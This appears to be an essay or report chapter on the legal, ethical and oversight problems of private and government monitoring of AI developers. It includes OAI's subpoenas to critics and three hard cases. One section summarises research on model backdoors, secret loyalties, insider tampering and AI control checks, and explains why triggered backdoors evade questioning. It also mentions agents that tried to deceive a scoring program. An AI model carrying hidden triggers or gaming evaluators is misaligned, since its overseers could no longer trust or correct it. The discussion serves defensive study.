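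This balance may not last. If open models match GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities during 2027, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects, criminals who use them may be able to do some of what only state agencies can do today. To keep its weights from these criminals, a developer would need much stronger security, which would also shut out many of the rival state's spies. The rival could then learn less about the developer's progress just as the models became more dangerous, and would have to rely more on inspections, if the developer's government allowed any.

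## Law, secrecy and accountability in non-state monitoring

A treaty inspector or an intelligence officer with a warrant may do things that would be crimes if anyone else did them. Private monitoring organisations have no such powers, so they are subject to the ordinary law on hacking, trade secrets and privacy. That law is fairly clear about how they may obtain information, but much less clear about what they may do with it.

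### What a private watcher may lawfully do

| Act | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Reading permits, buying satellite images | Lawful | Lawful |
| Testing a public model through an ordinary account | Lawful, though breaking the developer's terms can lead to a ban or a lawsuit | Much the same |
| Logging in with somebody else's password | Usually a crime | Usually a crime |
| Leaving a recorder in a meeting room | A crime | A crime in most countries |
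| Secretly recording a meeting one attends | Lawful under federal law, but a crime in California if the conversation is confidential | Depends on the country; a crime in Germany |
| Paying an employee for secret files | Theft of trade secrets | Unlawful, and often a crime |
| Keeping a file on a named engineer | Mostly lawful | Needs a legal justification, and the watcher must usually tell the engineer |

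The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids entering a computer system without authorisation. In 2021 the Supreme Court decided that a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for money had not broken this law, because he had permission to use the database. An analyst who breaks a developer's terms while using an ordinary account therefore probably does not break it either. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against computer systems treats breaches of terms of service similarly. The legal risk is greater once a developer has told the analyst to stay away. In 2016 an American appeals court held that a company had broken the law by continuing to collect data from Facebook after a formal warning.

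American and European trade-secret law allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they lawfully have, but not to bribe an employee for it. In 1970 an American court ruled that photographing a half-built DuPont chemical plant from a plane was also an improper way to discover trade secrets. A similar lawsuit against Epoch AI over satellite images of data centres would probably fail, because such images are far more common now and most data-centre cooling equipment is an ordinary commercial product. It might succeed if an image revealed a new design that the owner had tried to hide.

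Researchers who test models in good faith have patchy legal protection. The US Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The policy is about security flaws, and it's unclear whether it covers testing if a model lies. Since 2023, Belgium has protected hackers who report flaws promptly and do no unnecessary damage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, in which developers promise not to sue selected outside evaluators over good-faith testing.

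Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who disclose information rather than the organisations that receive it. California's SB 53 covers employees whose work includes managing the most serious risks, but only if they report to the authorities or to certain colleagues, so it doesn't cover an engineer who writes to a charity. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and sometimes people who go public, but it doesn't protect outside monitors who have never worked with the developer.

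### Harms of lawful watching

A published map of data centres can help someone who wants to attack one. Much of the information comes from permits and images that the attacker could also find, but the map may save them weeks of working out which substation supplies which building. The case for publication is that the owners would otherwise escape scrutiny, as xAI might have done over its extra gas turbines at Colossus 1. A tracker could allow that scrutiny by publishing a site's location, owner and total power, which are hard to hide anyway, without identifying the equipment that would be easiest to disable.

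Findings about what models can do create a similar problem. When AISI reported how little its simulated attack would cost with GLM-5.2, it alerted hospitals to coming cheap attacks but also showed criminals which model to download. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends that the government organise trial attacks on AI developers and classify the results, so that they don't become "roadmaps for adversaries". Classification makes sense for flaws in one company's systems, because that company can fix them. It is less useful for findings about a public model, because criminals can test the model themselves and thousands of hospitals need the warning. Testers should publish the score, the cost and the date, and withhold the prompts and any working attack code.

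Private dossiers on researchers are the hardest of these harms to control. A firm can lawfully record where an engineer works, which conferences she attends and where her parents live, then sell the file to somebody who wants to recruit or threaten her. There is a case for publishing a researcher's work with a military institute, or her shares in a company she evaluates, because the public has reason to know about them, but this does not extend to her home address.

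American law regulates some uses of such files. An employer who buys one to decide whether to hire the engineer needs her written permission, and she can dispute mistakes in it. A 2024 law forbids data brokers from selling sensitive personal data to buyers controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but a buyer can evade the ban through a front company. Governments also want lists of this kind. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests that American intelligence keep a list of the most important Chinese AI researchers. A Chinese agency could keep a similar list of Americans and buy part of it from an American firm.

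### Watchers as a danger to the model

Someone with enough access to study a model may also be able to tamper with it. Banerjee and Aarne use "AI integrity" to mean that a system is free of secret or unauthorised changes that could compromise its behaviour. An attacker might degrade a model's performance or make it serve someone else's interests.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. For example, a military drone might work normally in every test but refuse to fire when it sees a particular marking. A model with a secret loyalty would pursue somebody's interests in many different situations, without needing a trigger, and adapt its behaviour to avoid discovery.

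Backdoors are already possible. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher working alone put one in DeepSeek R1. They thought the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence needed for a secret loyalty, but might soon acquire them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed some of the necessary skills when they tried to deceive a scoring program, but nobody has publicly shown that a frontier model was secretly working for an outsider.

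Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and an attack by an insider moderately likely. Foreign intelligence services can recruit employees, and some employees have grievances or strong political beliefs. Executives can override security rules and give plausible reasons for unusual access. Junior engineers attract less attention and work directly with the weights and training data. A model that helps to train its successor can also be a source of attack.

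The same reasoning applies to evaluators, contractors and officials on secondment. Even if they are honest, a spy can steal their passwords. The danger depends on what their access permits. An evaluator who sends questions to a model on the developer's servers can't alter its weights. METR's team at Anthropic has company computers and can read far more, which can be enough to help an attacker. For instance, someone who knows how a developer filters its training data has a better chance of getting something past the filter. Banerjee and Aarne would divide this knowledge among several teams, though they concede that doing so gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system.

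They propose four kinds of check:

1. Infrastructure security aims to prevent tampering. The developer calculates a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, which changes if anyone alters them, and compares it regularly with that of the model in use. Several people must approve each release, and the logs are tamper-proof.
2. Data auditing looks for poisoned material in the training data and records where everything came from.
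3. Model auditing examines the model itself, by questioning it or by analysing its weights.
4. AI control assumes that the other checks may have failed. The developer or user restricts what the model may do and monitors it for malicious behaviour.

Banerjee and Aarne consider all four underdeveloped. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the model since it was approved, but the model may already have had a backdoor when it was approved. The weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare.

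Questioning a model is a poor way to find a backdoor. Random sampling can reveal a common fault, but if a backdoor activates only when the input contains one ministry's internal file names, a tester who doesn't know those names could ask millions of questions and notice nothing. Analysing the weights is often more effective, but it requires giving evaluators access to them, which increases the number of people who could tamper with the model. Developers can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on the company's own machines, with a copy they can read but not change or take away.

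### Who watches the watchers

Readers can judge a warning better if they know who paid for it. American charities must publish yearly accounts, but most can keep their donors' names private, and private intelligence firms don't have to name their clients. Full disclosure might frighten off donors who do business with a developer or a ministry. A reasonable compromise would be to name every large funder, and any smaller one that competes with the company under study.

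Motives other than money can distort a warning. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines the US government bringing the development of human-level AI into a single project. She would keep its intelligence division "strictly separate" from the teams building the AI, because the builders would benefit from exaggerated reports of Chinese progress, which could justify working faster. She notes that several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their own work less cautious.

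Private developers have the same conflict of interest when they report on competitors, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they accused Chinese companies of distillation. But completely separating the analysts from the people who build models would be a mistake, because the builders are best at recognising what a rival has done. Hastings-Woodhouse faces a similar difficulty with the project's own risks. A 1983 National Research Council report advised the American government to distinguish assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it, but didn't recommend separate staff for the two tasks, for fear that they would communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate them anyway and suggests weekly joint meetings. A company could at least ensure that the analysts who study foreign rivals don't answer to the executives who set release dates.

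She also proposes internal auditors for the project, possibly under a special inspector general. American inspectors general can see their agencies' records, demand documents and take complaints from whistleblowers. Private monitoring organisations have no equivalent, and no public body routinely checks whether an evaluator has deleted a developer's confidential files or whether an intelligence firm has sold a dossier to a stalker.

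Government monitors need auditing too. Banerjee and Aarne propose that teams from the intelligence agencies test developers' security by trying to break into their systems. A 1997 exercise sets a good precedent. In it, an NSA team used only public tools to expose serious weaknesses in military networks. But the teams would end up with a list of ways to break into the systems of companies that build frontier models. An inspector from outside the agencies should confirm that the teams have reported every weakness they found to the company concerned.

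That leaves the courts, which usually act only after the damage is done, and only if the victim knows about it. A European engineer can demand a copy of the file a firm holds on her. Most Americans have no such general right, though Californians do against many larger businesses.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Developers can also use the courts to investigate the people who monitor them. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the small AI policy charity Encode, with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents. The subpoena was part of OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk, according to SF Standard's *OpenAI thinks its critics are funded by billionaires* (2025). Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments against OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*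 (2025) reports that at least seven non-profits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas.

OpenAI said it wanted to know who was behind its critics. "This is about transparency in terms of who funded these organizations," its lawyer Ann O'Leary told the SF Standard. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure (The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). Calvin replied that Encode had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and called the subpoena intimidation.

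*OpenAI #15*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the nine requests to Encode, with commentary hostile to OpenAI. One asked about donations from Musk. Others asked for the name of every funder, with dates and amounts, and for all documents about SB 53, which the California legislature was then considering. Kwon said requests normally start this broad, and lawyers then negotiate over what the recipient hands over. Calvin objected to giving up his private communications and says OpenAI never replied.

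Kwon's explanation justifies some of these requests. Encode had taken a side in the lawsuit, so it was fair to ask whether Musk was paying for its work. His explanation does not justify demanding everything Encode had written about a bill that would regulate OpenAI. He is right that lawyers often ask for too much and settle for less, but Encode had three full-time employees, and bargaining with the lawyers of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars takes time and money.

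The Midas Project, another watchdog, had an even weaker connection to the case. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, says that it took no part in the lawsuit, but Kwon replied that it had campaigned for the same outcome as Musk. Johnston recalls that OpenAI asked about every former employee the group had spoken to and what the group had said to them (Landymore, *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*). He also says that insurance brokers later refused to cover the group because of news reports about the case. The request about former employees matters most for monitoring because, even if a watchdog hands over nothing, its sources now know that a developer may try to obtain their names.

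On a related matter, a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI's further demands for documents about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and any role Meta had played in it on 29 August 2025, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). The decision did not settle whether the subpoenas to the charities were proper. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was also critical, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and warning against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

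Anthropic watches some of its critics too. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* summarises an investigation by The American Prospect, which found a job advertisement for a specialist to track threats including terrorism, crime and "activism". A security manager at Anthropic had also said that a commercial alert service gave the company an hour's warning that a protest would start early, so that its executives could avoid it. The company has reason to worry about violence. One user told its chatbot that he had bought a rifle and had the chief executive in his sights, though he later said he was joking and police did not arrest him. But listing activism beside terrorism encourages analysts to treat lawful protest as a threat. This kind of monitoring is also harder to challenge than a subpoena, because protesters may never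 learn of it and no judge reviews it.

### Three hard cases

If an anonymous source sends a disarmament charity the weights of an unreleased model and claims that the model can design weapons, the charity should not run, copy or share it. The charity could be liable for misusing a trade secret if it uses weights it knows are stolen, and one careless upload could put the model beyond anyone's control. A test also might not show what the original model can do, because somebody may have altered the file, and only the developer can confirm that its fingerprint matches the original.

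The charity should disconnect the storage device, call a lawyer, and tell the developer that its weights have leaked, without volunteering the source's identity. American law lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. A government institute could then test the model securely. If the source had sent a suppressed safety report instead, the charity would have a much better case for publishing it. The US Supreme Court has protected a broadcaster that aired an illegally recorded conversation of public importance but had no part in recording it, and the EU's trade-secrets directive has an exception for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. The case for publishing weights is weaker because they reveal little to a reader and would give everyone the model's dangerous ability.

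A private security firm testing a model under a confidentiality contract might find, two weeks before the planned release, that the model can shut down hospital networks. The firm should first tell the developer's senior management in writing and ask what they will do before the release. If they do nothing, it should warn a government testing office in confidence. This may breach the contract, because legal protection for reporting a crime may not apply if releasing the model is lawful. The firm should accept that risk if the danger is serious and its evidence is strong. It should go public only if the office does nothing and hospitals could use the warning, and it should then describe the danger without revealing how to carry out the attack.

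The firm must not sell the warning to its other clients, since that would exploit a public danger for private gain and make its motives hard to defend in court. A contract clause letting it report grave dangers to a named authority would have prevented much of the difficulty, and any firm that tests frontier models should insist on one before it starts.

An intelligence agency may ask an independent evaluator for its notes on a developer's unreleased model. The evaluator should find out whether this is a request or a legal order. It can challenge an order in court but may have to obey it. If it is only a request, the evaluator should refuse and tell the developer, unless the law forbids telling them. The notes contain the developer's secrets and perhaps remarks that employees made in confidence. Developers would stop admitting an evaluator that gave such material to an intelligence agency,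 and a foreign government would never accept it as a neutral inspector.

The agency doesn't need the notes, even though its secret intelligence might let it recognise a danger in them that the evaluator had missed. That possibility is a good reason to cooperate, but the agency can send its question to the developer or ask a civilian institute to run the relevant test. The evaluator should make an exception for specific evidence of an imminent attack, and pass on only what the agency needs to stop it. As far as the law allows, it should also publish each year how many such requests it received and granted.
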